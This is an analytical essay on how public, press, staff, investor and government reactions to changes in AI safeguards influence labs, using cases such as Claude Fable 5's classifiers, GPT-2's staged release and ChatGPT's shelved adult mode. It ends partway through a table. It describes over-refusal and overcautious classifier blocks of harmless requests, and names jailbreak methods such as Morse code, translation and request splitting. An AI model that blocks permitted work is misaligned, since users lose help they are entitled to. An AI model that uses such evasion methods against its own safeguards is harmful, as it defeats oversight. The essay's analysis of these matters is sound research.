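# How the public and the press read changes to AI safeguards, and how their reactions shape what AI labs do

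## What AI safeguards are, and who reacts when they change

An AI safeguard is anything a developer does to limit harmful use or harmful behaviour of an AI model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines the term just as broadly. Safeguards range from the way a company trains a model to the rules it writes for customers. The companies that build the most capable models, usually known as AI labs, often change these measures, either loosening them to let a model do more or tightening them to let it do less. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have each done both since the start of 2025, and the changes have usually drawn complaints.

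No single safeguard is reliable, so labs layer several so that the model is not left unprotected if one fails. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the engineering term "defence-in-depth" for this approach.

### The layers

The innermost layer is training, in which developers teach a model to refuse certain requests. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal. Some people try to get the forbidden answer with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, such as writing the request in Morse code, translating it into Swahili, or splitting it into innocent-looking pieces. Developers then train the model to resist the jailbreaks they know about. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many leading models now resist most of these methods, but attackers keep finding new ones.

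Users can see individual refusals but have trouble noticing when a model's refusals change, because the lab need not announce the change and nobody remembers last month's answers very well. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) presents AI Watchman, a tool built to track such changes. It runs biweekly, asking models from OpenAI and the Chinese lab DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social issues and logging the refusals. The results confirmed that GPT-5 refused less than the older GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, a loosening that OpenAI had announced. They also showed tightenings that OpenAI had not announced. GPT-4.1 refused far more text about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion in early September. Repeating an encyclopaedia is an unusual request, so the refusal rates (1.2% to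 3.9%, depending on the model) are probably a poor guide to what ordinary users encounter. Outsiders can only guess why the refusals changed, but they can detect unannounced changes if someone measures regularly.

Classifiers are smaller AI systems that run alongside the model, check requests or answers, and block those they flag as dangerous. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a launch announcement from June, describes a large deployment of them. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or one that looks like an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competitor's, a less capable model answers instead and the user gets a notice. This is called a fallback, and it is softer than an outright refusal. Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously and accepted many false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard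 blocks. By Anthropic's figures, the classifiers fired in under 5% of sessions on average. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" triggered one.

Two months later, Anthropic loosened the safeguards, as *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains. Staff rewrote the classifier's written rules to exempt benign uses, produced new training data from those rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use material (work that could help make either a cure or a weapon). In Anthropic's testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. Users could notice this change because they had been getting the notices. They may also have noticed charges for blocked requests. Anthropic tells customers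 on its help pages that it charges for some requests that a classifier blocks before any answer appears, to deter coordinated attacks on the safeguards. Wrongly blocked customers can complain at once, but a dangerous request that the classifier misses may stay unknown to everyone except the attacker.

Account and age checks give different people different safeguards on the same model. Anthropic offers vetted organisations Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, and its September *System Card* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the 5.1 versions. In January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) that ChatGPT would estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT*, the signals include the hours of use and the age of the account, and flagged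 accounts lose access to content such as graphic violence and sexual roleplay. An adult whom the system takes for a teenager can send a selfie or an identity document to an outside firm, Persona. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that Persona deletes it within seven days and that OpenAI never receives it. The Decoder also pointed out that OpenAI had promised adults some of the restricted material, which made age checks a necessary first step. The same change can therefore restrict a fifteen-year-old's account and prepare the way for looser safeguards on her parents' accounts. Users see only their own accounts, so they can't tell how often the system guesses wrong.

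Safeguards also include written rules. A usage policy sets out what customers may use a model for, and contracts add terms for particular buyers. Dai and colleagues note that OpenAI changed its moderation policies in February 2025, shortly after the US presidency changed hands, to give priority to "intellectual freedom". Anyone can compare two versions of a public policy, but a private contract is visible mostly to its parties. Anthropic did publish one tightening of its terms with Fable 5, a requirement to keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. Written rules and a model's behavior can each change without the other.

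The outermost layer is the frontier safety framework, a lab's published plan for handling severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it revised in 2026. A lab could tighten such a plan by adding a required test before release, or loosen it by making a firm commitment conditional. The text is public, but compliance is much harder to check. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, many companies have published voluntary frameworks, few jurisdictions have begun to put such requirements into law, and developers often keep key information to themselves. The nearest thing to a public record is the system card, a document a lab publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards.

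### Visible is one thing, effective another

A visible safeguard is one that users or the public can observe in action. Substantive safety is the actual reduction in expected harm, whether or not anyone sees it. A safeguard can be visible without reducing expected harm.

| | Effective | Ineffective |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible** | A classifier stops a request for help with a cyberattack and tells the user so. | A model refuses a dangerous request in English, then answers it in Swahili. |
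| **Hidden** | Monitoring picks out a pattern of misuse and the lab closes the account; other users never notice. | A monitor scans the model's written reasoning for harmful plans, but training against that monitor has made the reasoning an unreliable guide. |

"Effective" is a matter of degree. For the top left cell, Anthropic reported that when an outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful cyber requests, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, the model complied with none of them. More than 1,000 hours of a public bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak, a method that makes the model behave as if it had no safeguards. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test, and Anthropic itself selected all of these results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similarly qualified assessment of the hidden cells, finding that monitoring is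 often effective but less so against attackers who tune their methods to defeat it.

The protein question doesn't fit neatly into the table. Blocking it prevented no harm, but the same classifier may later block a request about a pathogen. Someone who sees only the classifier's mistakes can't tell which column it belongs in.

A lab can also move a safeguard from one row to the other. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic's limit on help with building frontier AI models worked silently. After users objected, Anthropic turned it into an openly announced fallback and recorded the change in the log of the model's system card.

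### Who reacts, and what they can do

Reputational pressure is the gain or loss a lab expects from what others think of its conduct, and how much it matters depends on who those others are.

Users can complain, cancel, switch to a competitor, or jailbreak the model. Anthropic has described Fable 5 as a product used by hundreds of millions of people, so a fallback in even a few percent of sessions irritates many customers.

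Reporters decide which safeguard changes to cover. They have no direct power over labs, but they reach people who will never read a system card.

Staff know things that the other audiences do not, and they can argue internally, resign, or take what they know to the authorities or the public. They also help make the decisions. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford thesis based on 42 interviews, cites a senior OpenAI employee who said that almost all release decisions there begin with many people in the organisation trying out the model.

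Investors fund computing power and can withhold the money or attach conditions to it. Their reactions are the hardest to document because much of this happens in private.

Governments can buy, regulate or forbid AI models, and they are the only one of these audiences that can force a product offline in an evening. The Trump administration announced in July 2025 that federal agencies would contract only for models that are "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral". The US government went much further on 12 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), an export control order reached the company at 5:21 pm that day and barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to comply. It wrote that the letter gave no specifics, that officials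 seemed to have learned of a jailbreak, and that the demonstration it had reviewed found only minor software flaws that were already known. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Fable 5 was available to users again by early August.

### GPT-2: caution or publicity?

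These audiences can interpret the same decision differently, as OpenAI found in 2019. GPT-2, a forerunner of the language models behind ChatGPT, could continue a short prompt with several fairly coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), posted on 14 February, OpenAI said it would withhold the full version because it feared the model would be used for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released a much smaller version instead. The post called the decision an experiment and said OpenAI was not sure it was right. The next day, the Independent ran the story under the headline *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019), which left out that uncertainty.

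Many researchers suspected a stunt. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* listed François Chollet, founder of the Keras programming library, among those who called it one. The digital-rights group EFF pointed out that a few journalists had used the full model before publication, and that headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" followed. According to a commentary from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, machine-learning researchers complained of hype and damage to scientific openness, while people in AI policy mostly approved.

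OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November. In OpenAI's own review of the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported minimal evidence of misuse. They did find people discussing misuse online, but they attributed this to media attention and saw it decline by mid-May. OpenAI's warning therefore seems to have briefly interested some potential misusers. Other researchers reproduced the model, and one group published its version. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the intent but questioned "all the fanfare". By November others had released bigger models, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field a complete test case of a staged release,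 according to its *GPT-2 1.5B release*.

The inside account supports both readings. Shevlane's senior interviewee said that OpenAI held the model back because of possible misuse and also as "a symbolic thing", to change publishing habits before the stakes rose. The staff also expected Google to publish similar work and wanted to frame the discussion first. Attention was therefore part of the plan, but critics suspected a different motive, attracting investment as OpenAI moved away from non-profit status. The uneventful outcome would have looked much the same whether the model was harmless or the delay was well judged, so it does not settle the matter.

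### Where the disagreement lies

There are three main views of how these reactions affect a lab's incentives. The most hopeful is that public pressure holds labs to their promises, because a lab that drops a published commitment risks losing customers, staff, good press and the patience of officials.

A more suspicious view is that pressure rewards visible safeguards over effective ones, because audiences can only reward what they notice. It resembles an older academic complaint about "ethics-washing", in which ethical language protects a company's reputation without constraining what the company does. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) found some form of the word "ethics" in only 16 of 424 articles on OpenAI's website, but 687 uses of "safe" and its variants in 2024 alone. These counts show which vocabulary OpenAI prefers, but not whether its safety work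 is real.

The third view is that pressure works against cautious labs. Safeguards annoy the many users they block, and the people they protect rarely know it, so a careful lab loses business to a less careful one.

These views lead to different predictions. If customers who object to a change stay anyway, or leave and soon return, broken promises and heavy-handed filters do a lab little harm. If users can tell a refusal from a real protection, the suspicious view is much weaker. Accountability also depends on the press reporting policy changes accurately, and on labs faring no worse when they disclose a weakness than when they keep quiet about it.

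Labs also face the practical problem of being believed when they announce a change. Economists would look for a costly signal, an act that convinces because an insincere actor would lose too much by doing it. Withholding GPT-2 lost OpenAI goodwill among researchers, but it also brought the lab a great deal of attention, so a lab that only wanted publicity might have done the same.

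## The view that public pressure holds labs to their promises

Few laws oblige AI labs to keep the safeguards they describe, so most of their promises are voluntary. The hopeful view is that labs will mostly keep their word anyway. This requires only that they care what others think of them and expect criticism if they break a promise.

When a lab promises something in public, for example that its chatbot will treat anyone who might be a child as a child, it gives outsiders a standard to check its conduct against. Critics then only need to show that the lab isn't doing what it said, which is usually easier to prove and to report than harm. If the lab breaks its word and people notice, customers, job applicants, investors and officials trust it less, and the lab wants something from each of them. A lab that expects this will weigh the loss of trust before deciding whether to break a promise.

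Suppose a lab would gain *g* by breaking a promise and lose *c* if the relevant people noticed, and that the chance of their noticing is *p*. A lab that considers only money breaks the promise when *g* is greater than *p* × *c*. In an invented example, the gain is $50 million and the loss is $400 million. With a 10% chance of exposure, the expected loss is $40 million, so the lab breaks the promise. With a 20% chance, the expected loss is $80 million, so the lab keeps it. The public would be equally angry in both cases, but is more likely to find out in the second. A lot therefore depends on reporters, and on whether the promise is specific enough for anyone to recognise a breach.

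Supporters can fairly argue that the record understates the effect, since the news doesn't cover ideas that labs drop for fear of an outcry. This also makes the view hard to test, because supporters could attribute any restraint to public pressure. The useful cases are those where a company announced something, was criticized and then backed down.

### Boycotts that work without lost sales

Public pressure may work even if angry customers mostly keep buying. Brayden King, a professor of management at Northwestern University's Kellogg School, has studied consumer boycotts, and his results suggest that lost sales are not the main threat they pose.

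*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King 2008) examines why some boycotted companies give in and others don't. King used newspaper reports of corporate boycotts in the United States between 1990 and 2005, according to civilresistance.info's entry *Brayden King*. A quarter of the companies conceded, according to his publication list at the Scholars Strategy Network. Companies were most likely to concede if their reputation had already declined and they were getting a lot of bad press.

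Sales seem to have played a small part. *Do Boycotts Work?* (Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research) quotes King as saying, "The typical boycott doesn't have much impact on sales revenue," and reports that media attention mattered more than petition signatures. People who publicly support a boycott rarely change what they buy, according to *It's time to talk to the activists* (CorpComms Magazine, 2021). But shareholders did react, and *Boycotts and the bottom line* (Kellogg School, 2011) gives King's estimate that a target's share price fell by nearly 1% for each day of national print coverage.

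Others who deal with the company react too. King found in 2012 that companies facing many challenges from environmental activists got worse environmental risk ratings, which hurt their financial performance. McDonnell found that after a boycott, politicians returned a larger share of the company's donations, and the company received fewer invitations to appear before Congress and fewer government contracts.

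This is good support for the mechanism, with some limits. Only one in four companies gave in, even though these boycotts had drawn newspaper coverage, and the rate for all boycotts is presumably lower. The share-price figure may partly reflect reverse causation, since reporters may cover a company for longer if it is already in trouble. An organised boycott also comes with a demand that managers can grant, which general anger at an AI lab often lacks. Still, if the pattern holds for AI labs, the 2026 boycott of ChatGPT could have mattered to OpenAI even if few subscribers left for good.

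### ChatGPT's "adult mode"

The best example for the hopeful view is OpenAI's plan to let ChatGPT write erotica. The company had been considering it since May 2024, when it published the first Model Spec, its rules for how its models should behave. Joanne Jang, who helped write the rules, told NPR in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2024) that OpenAI wanted to start a conversation about whether erotic text and nude images should always be off limits. "This doesn't mean that we are trying now to create AI porn," she added.

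The first real loosening came in February 2025. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) presented a new version of the rules as a defence of intellectual freedom and did not mention erotica. But the new rules themselves allowed ChatGPT to produce erotica or gore where a scientific, historical, news or creative context made it appropriate, according to an Ars Technica report reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI Eases Content Restrictions For ChatGPT With New 'Grown-Up Mode'* (2025). Reddit users soon found that the filters had relaxed. OpenAI also said that it would stop writing a blog post for every update, so anyone wanting to follow later changes would have to compare versions.

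In August 2025 a podcast host asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to name a decision that was best for the world but not for winning the AI race. He thought for five seconds and answered, "Well, we haven't put a sex bot avatar in ChatGPT yet." 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality* quoted the exchange two months later, when it had become embarrassing. Also in August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that he had discussed methods with ChatGPT.

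In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, published in September, Altman (2025) wrote that OpenAI's internal phrase was "Treat our adult users like adults", and that for teenagers the company would put safety ahead of privacy and freedom. OpenAI was already building the age-prediction system it would announce in January, and Altman promised that whenever the company was unsure of someone's age, it would "play it safe" and treat that person as a minor.

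On 14 October OpenAI introduced a council of outside researchers and clinicians to advise it on users' mental health. The company wrote in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) that it remained responsible for its own decisions. Within hours, Altman posted on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults in December, once age checks were more fully in place. He cited the principle about adults and said tight rules had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users", as quoted in Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash*. The Wall Street Journal later reported a commercial reason as well. Altman had suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue, according to the summary of the Journal's report in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. His staff had no warning of the post.

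Sam Altman's plan to allow erotica for adults on ChatGPT drew criticism. The entrepreneur Mark Cuban predicted that parents would not trust the age filter and would keep their children off ChatGPT. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which campaigns against pornography, objected to erotic chatbots even for adults. A lawyer told the BBC that OpenAI was treating people as guinea pigs. The US Federal Trade Commission already had an inquiry open into chatbots and minors. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*, reports Altman's reply that the erotica point had blown up "much more than I thought it was going to". Altman did not withdraw the plan, which he compared to R-rated films, and wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world".

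OpenAI's written rules stayed stricter than his post. Its *Model Spec* (2025), in the version dated 27 October, still did not allow erotica by default. OpenAI had changed "creative" to "artistic" in the list of exceptions, and wrote that it was still "exploring" how to allow more.

OpenAI missed its December launch date, and an executive gave the first quarter of 2026 as the new one. In January OpenAI briefed its advisory council, whose members objected unanimously. They argued that AI erotica could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access it. One member, referring to users who had formed intense bonds with ChatGPT before killing themselves, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it planned to go ahead.

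Some OpenAI staff were worried too. Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy, lost her job soon after raising concerns about the plan, according to the Wall Street Journal. TechRadar reports that OpenAI said it dismissed her over an allegation of discrimination, and that her objections had nothing to do with it. She called the allegation "absolutely false".

In early March OpenAI delayed the feature a second time, with a spokesperson telling Android Authority (2026) and other reporters that it would work on things that were "a higher priority for more users right now". By then the plan covered only text. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that it still believed in treating adults like adults but needed more time. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved adult mode indefinitely and wanted long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment before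 deciding. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives the fullest summary of that report.

### What a 12% error rate means

The age checker was the weak point. The Wall Street Journal reported that it at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, and that ChatGPT had about 100 million under-age users a week. At that rate, ChatGPT could have treated about 12 million children and teenagers as adults in a given week, though many of them would never have asked for erotica. An error rate of 1% would still have meant about a million minors misclassified.

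The Financial Times gave a figure of roughly 10%, which The Next Web describes as the share of all users the system might put in the wrong group. That may not be the error rate for minors, so multiplying it by the number of minors would be a mistake.

OpenAI could have lowered the 12% of minors classified as adults by requiring stronger evidence before treating anyone as an adult, but this would have put more adults in the teenage version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that adults were already complaining about being put there. Requiring an identity document from everyone who wanted erotica would have been more reliable but less private. The promise to "play it safe" when in doubt doesn't help much, because it covers only users whose age the system flags as uncertain, and many of the minors it misclassifies are not flagged.

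The story is therefore a slightly odd example of a lab keeping its promises. OpenAI had told adults that they would get erotica in December, and parents that teenagers' safety came first. It could not do both with the age checker it had, and shelving the feature broke the promise to adults. The accountability view can explain this only if it makes the more modest claim that pressure favours whichever promise has the stronger audience behind it.

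### Was it the public?

Press accounts of the shelving mostly credit insiders. Criticism from investors and resistance among staff were reportedly decisive, according to heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*. OpenAI also had engineering problems. It had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and when engineers added data that included it, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. The company was also moving towards business products and away from what it called "side quests", and it dropped its video app Sora in the same week, as TechSpot (2026) reported. The project had continued for five months after the outcry of October, and these other factors could explain its shelving without any public pressure.

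The investors' concerns are the best reason to think public pressure played a part in OpenAI's decision to shelve adult mode. Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that some investors had asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". Investors who worry about a company's reputation are responding to public anger, or at least to the prospect of it. They had a recent example in Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Its users had flooded X with images that undressed real people, some of them minors, and several regions had responded with bans. OpenAI was also facing at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths, and in the week it shelved adult mode, it listed them among the main risks to its business in a document for investors. The case fits King's findings closely, because the company's reputation was already damaged,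 the press was hostile, and the threat reached management through people who had money at stake.

The advisers' case gives this view mixed support. OpenAI formed the council after a backlash over the first known suicide of a minor linked to ChatGPT, according to the Ars Technica report excerpted in Briefly's *OpenAI's own mental health experts unanimously opposed "naughty" ChatGPT launch*, so public anger helped give these experts their role. But their advice in January was a professional judgement that they would probably have given even if nobody had been angry with the company, and it didn't change the plan at the time. Their vote became public in March, shortly before OpenAI shelved the plan, but the company had already announced the second delay, so the timing is weak evidence that the publicity led to the decision.

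OpenAI's staff may have influenced the public more than the public influenced them. Employees worried about compulsive use, about users drifting towards more extreme material, and about whether erotica had anything to do with the company's mission. They could have had these worries without any public anger. Much of what outsiders know about the age checker and the council's vote comes from reporting on OpenAI's internal discussions, and without it the public would have known far less about what there was to object to.

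The change of strategy is harder to rule out. Sora used a lot of computing power for the revenue it brought in, and a company cutting such projects might have cut adult mode too. But there was clearly some demand. Nolan cites a study by the investment firm Ark Invest, in which adult AI platforms' share of a market once dominated by OnlyFans rose from 1.5% to 14.5% in a year. Altman expected growth from erotica, but investors thought the gain too small for the risk. Reputation was probably a large part of that risk, alongside the lawsuits and the state laws on age checks, but nobody outside the company can say how large a part.

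Public anger seems to have contributed to the decision but not to have been enough by itself. Conditions were about as favourable for public pressure as they could be. Altman had announced the plan to the whole world, so *p* was close to 1, and investors considered *g* small. The case is therefore weak evidence about promises that are expensive to keep, such as holding back a profitable model until it passes a safety test, or about unannounced changes a lab makes in a long document.

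### After the shelving

The Brazilian newspaper Crítica reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) that, in September 2026, adult mode still had no launch date and the existing limits on erotica still applied.

OpenAI has done more to keep its promise to parents. In August it launched ChatGPT for Teens and began applying it to every user it could identify as under 18 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). This version avoids romantic language, does not suggest that it has feelings for the user, and has tighter limits on subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and explicit sexual content. The launch drew a new criticism. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, argued that the company had shown it could switch off harmful features and was choosing to leave them on for adults.

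In October Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews technology for families, published its tests of the teenage version of ChatGPT. Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that guardrails OpenAI said it had included were not working as promised. Anyone with an account can check whether ChatGPT writes erotica, but only an organisation with time to run tests found that the protections for teenagers were failing.

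## The view that pressure rewards the safeguards people can see

Parents could see that ChatGPT had an age checker, but they learned its error rate only from the press. Until then, OpenAI could get credit for the checker without being blamed for its errors. The suspicious view of public pressure starts from the fact that people can see that a safeguard exists without seeing how well it works.

A lab has limited staff, computing power and time before each release. If it puts more of these into visible safeguards to win approval, it will take some of them from work whose absence outsiders wouldn't notice. In the worst case, the lab's response to public demands for more safety makes its product more dangerous.

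A lab can favor visible safeguards without anyone there being cynical. A manager who assigns engineers to fix an embarrassing answer that has spread on social media probably believes she is making the product safer, and she may be right. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, treats anything a developer visibly does as a possible signal of good conduct, and warns against taking a misleading signal as proof of bad intentions. She uses "fakeability" to mean how easily a company could send a signal without doing the thing it stands for. Refusals are hard to judge by this measure because the model really does refuse, but only until someone finds a jailbreak.

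### Teachers, builders and bonuses

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) gave a precise version of this worry in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, which studies an employer who wants a worker to do several things, some easier to measure than others. One of their examples is the American dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder, while opponents thought they would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

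Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that opponents of tying teachers' pay to test scores could be right even if the test measured basic skills perfectly. A bonus makes teachers work harder, but it also steers their attention toward the test, which leaves less for other teaching. If teaching basic skills competes with other teaching for a teacher's effort, the employer should pay a smaller bonus than the test alone would justify.

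Sometimes the best bonus is zero. A homeowner can easily check whether a builder finishes on time, but courtesy and attention to detail are harder to measure. Suppose the job is worthless without that care, and time spent on speed leaves less time for it. The homeowner then does best to pay a flat fee, because any bonus for finishing early would draw all of the builder's attention to speed. This result depends on the builder being willing to do some work without a bonus, which Holmstrom and Milgrom assume because people often enjoy their work up to a point.

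An AI lab is like the teacher whose bonus depends on test scores, except that the lab is rewarded for refusals. A school board can scrap a bonus that backfires, but nobody can scrap the lab's reward for visible safeguards, because it comes from many separate complaints, headlines and purchases.

### A worked example

A small version of the model shows how pressure could reduce safety. A lab chooses an amount *v* of visible effort, such as refusals and the notices that Claude Fable 5 shows when it blocks a request. It also chooses an amount *s* of substantive effort that outsiders can't see, such as watching for patterns of misuse. Each unit of visible effort earns the lab a reward *p*, a symbol that earlier stood for the chance of exposure. Each unit of substantive effort earns *q* even though it is hidden, because it prevents accidents that would later lose the lab money and embarrass it.

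The lab earns *pv* + *qs* from visible effort *v* and substantive effort *s*, at a cost of *v*²/2 + *s*²/2 + *kvs*. The squared terms mean that each extra unit of effort costs more than the one before. *k*, between −1 and 1, measures how much the two kinds of effort compete. If *k* is 0.5, each unit of visible effort adds 0.5 to the cost of the next unit of substantive effort, perhaps because the same engineers do both.

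The lab keeps adding each kind of effort until one more unit would cost as much as it earns:

*p* = *v* + *ks*

*q* = *s* + *kv*

The second equation gives *s* = *q* − *kv*. Putting that into the first gives *p* = *v* + *kq* − *k*²*v*, and therefore

*v* = (*p* − *kq*) / (1 − *k*²)

By the same steps,

*s* = (*q* − *kp*) / (1 − *k*²)

The reward for visible effort has a minus sign in the last formula, so a bigger reward reduces substantive effort whenever *k* is positive.

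Whether the public ends up less safe depends on how much harm each kind of effort prevents. Suppose a unit of substantive effort, which outsiders can't see, prevents four times as much harm as a unit of visible effort, so that harm reduction is *v* + 4*s*, and let *q* be 0.6 and *k* be 0.5. These numbers are invented. When *p* is 1, visible effort is 0.93, substantive effort is 0.13 and harm reduction is 1.47. If the public then starts to care more about the safeguards it sees, and *p* rises to 1.2, visible effort also rises to 1.2. Outsiders see a lab trying nearly 30% harder, but substantive effort has fallen to 0 and harm reduction has fallen by 18%, to 1.2.

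The decline stops when *p* reaches 1.2, because the lab then has no hidden work left to give up. Above that, extra visible effort makes the public safer, but *p* has to reach about 1.47 before the public is as safe as it was at the start.

### When the result fails

With these weights, a bigger reward for visible effort reduces safety only if *k* is above 0.25. If *k* is 0.1, the same rise in *p* increases harm reduction slightly, from 2.97 to 3.09, because the lab can do more visible work without giving up much other work.

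Nobody has measured *k* for a real lab, and it probably varies with the time available. Over a couple of years, a lab can hire more people and buy more computers, so the two kinds of work need not compete much. A few weeks before a launch, they compete for the same people. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some safety testers now get days with a new model before its release, where they used to get weeks. The suspicious view predicts such cuts to work that customers never see, but a race to release models would also shorten testing, even if the public took no interest in refusals.

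Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the hard-to-measure tasks to another. A lab could similarly give its hidden safety work to a separate team with its own budget, so that public outcry over chatbot manners doesn't pull people off that work. Senior managers would still set both budgets, so this would lower *k*, but not to zero.

The result also fails if outsiders can observe a little of the hidden work. Suppose the outcry that raises *p* from 1 to 1.2 also raises *q*, because some critics ask about more than refusals. If *q* rises by only 0.06, from 0.6 to 0.66, harm reduction doesn't fall. If *q* rises by 0.2, as much as *p*, harm reduction climbs to 2.13. At least with these numbers, the suspicious view holds only if outsiders pay more attention to the safeguards they can see and remain almost unaware of substantive safety work.

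Some outsiders are trying to check the labs' safeguards, as Common Sense Media did when it tested ChatGPT for Teens. Researchers at McGill University held long adversarial conversations with the consumer apps of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI for the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), published in June. They tested the apps against the categories of harm in a proposed Canadian law. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades the labs. Anthropic came first in its July index with a C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

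The institute also found that the biggest companies had weakened key safety commitments as their models grew more powerful. This clearly counts against the hopeful view, but it doesn't fully fit the suspicious one either. Anyone can read a published commitment, so we would expect a lab that cared only about appearances to keep it. Perhaps the labs judged, correctly, that few people would compare the old text with the new.

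Accidents are the other reason for *q* to be above zero. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a market in which one company provides an AI model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency's reputation suffers. In Tsoy's model, competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profits. The AI company may invest too little, because the fees it negotiates give it only part of the benefit.

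This suggests that labs have a reason to do hidden safety work, but a weaker one than they should. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors and leaves out catastrophes. The reward for preventing catastrophes is probably weaker still, because a lab that skips the work may go years without a disaster and look just as safe as one that did it.

### What the labs published

If pressure rewards the safeguards people can see, the labs' research should lean towards problems that embarrass them. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and considered what the companies stood to gain from each line of work.

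The largest group, with 39% of the papers, was about training models on human feedback or something similar. Delaney and colleagues point out that the established methods in this group stop chatbots from giving offensive answers, which immediately protects a company's reputation. More speculative methods in the group, such as debate, bring less reputational benefit for now. In debate, two AI systems argue and a human judges, so that people can supervise systems that know more than they do. The researchers found no papers on controlling an AI system that might be working against its developer.

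The focus on training with human feedback fits the view that research follows public reward, but this training also makes a chatbot more useful, which is reason enough to fund it. The second-largest group of papers, at 24%, was about interpretability, the attempt to work out what is happening inside a model. Customers never see that work, and it does little to prevent embarrassing answers. A sceptic could reply that publishing a paper is also a way to be seen working on safety. The count also leaves out the companies' unpublished work, which probably includes much of the work on less visible safeguards.

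### Safetywashing

A lab can also get credit for safety without shifting any effort. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave that name to presenting ordinary improvements in a model's abilities as progress on safety. They asked how many safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, made this possible.

They first needed a single number for how capable each model was. They took the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, including exam questions, school mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of those scores on which the models differed most. That combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in the scores, and each model's value on it became its capabilities score.

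They then used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the models' order on this score with their order on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. They scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
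| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups alike when making decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists attempts to get round its refusals | −0.31 |
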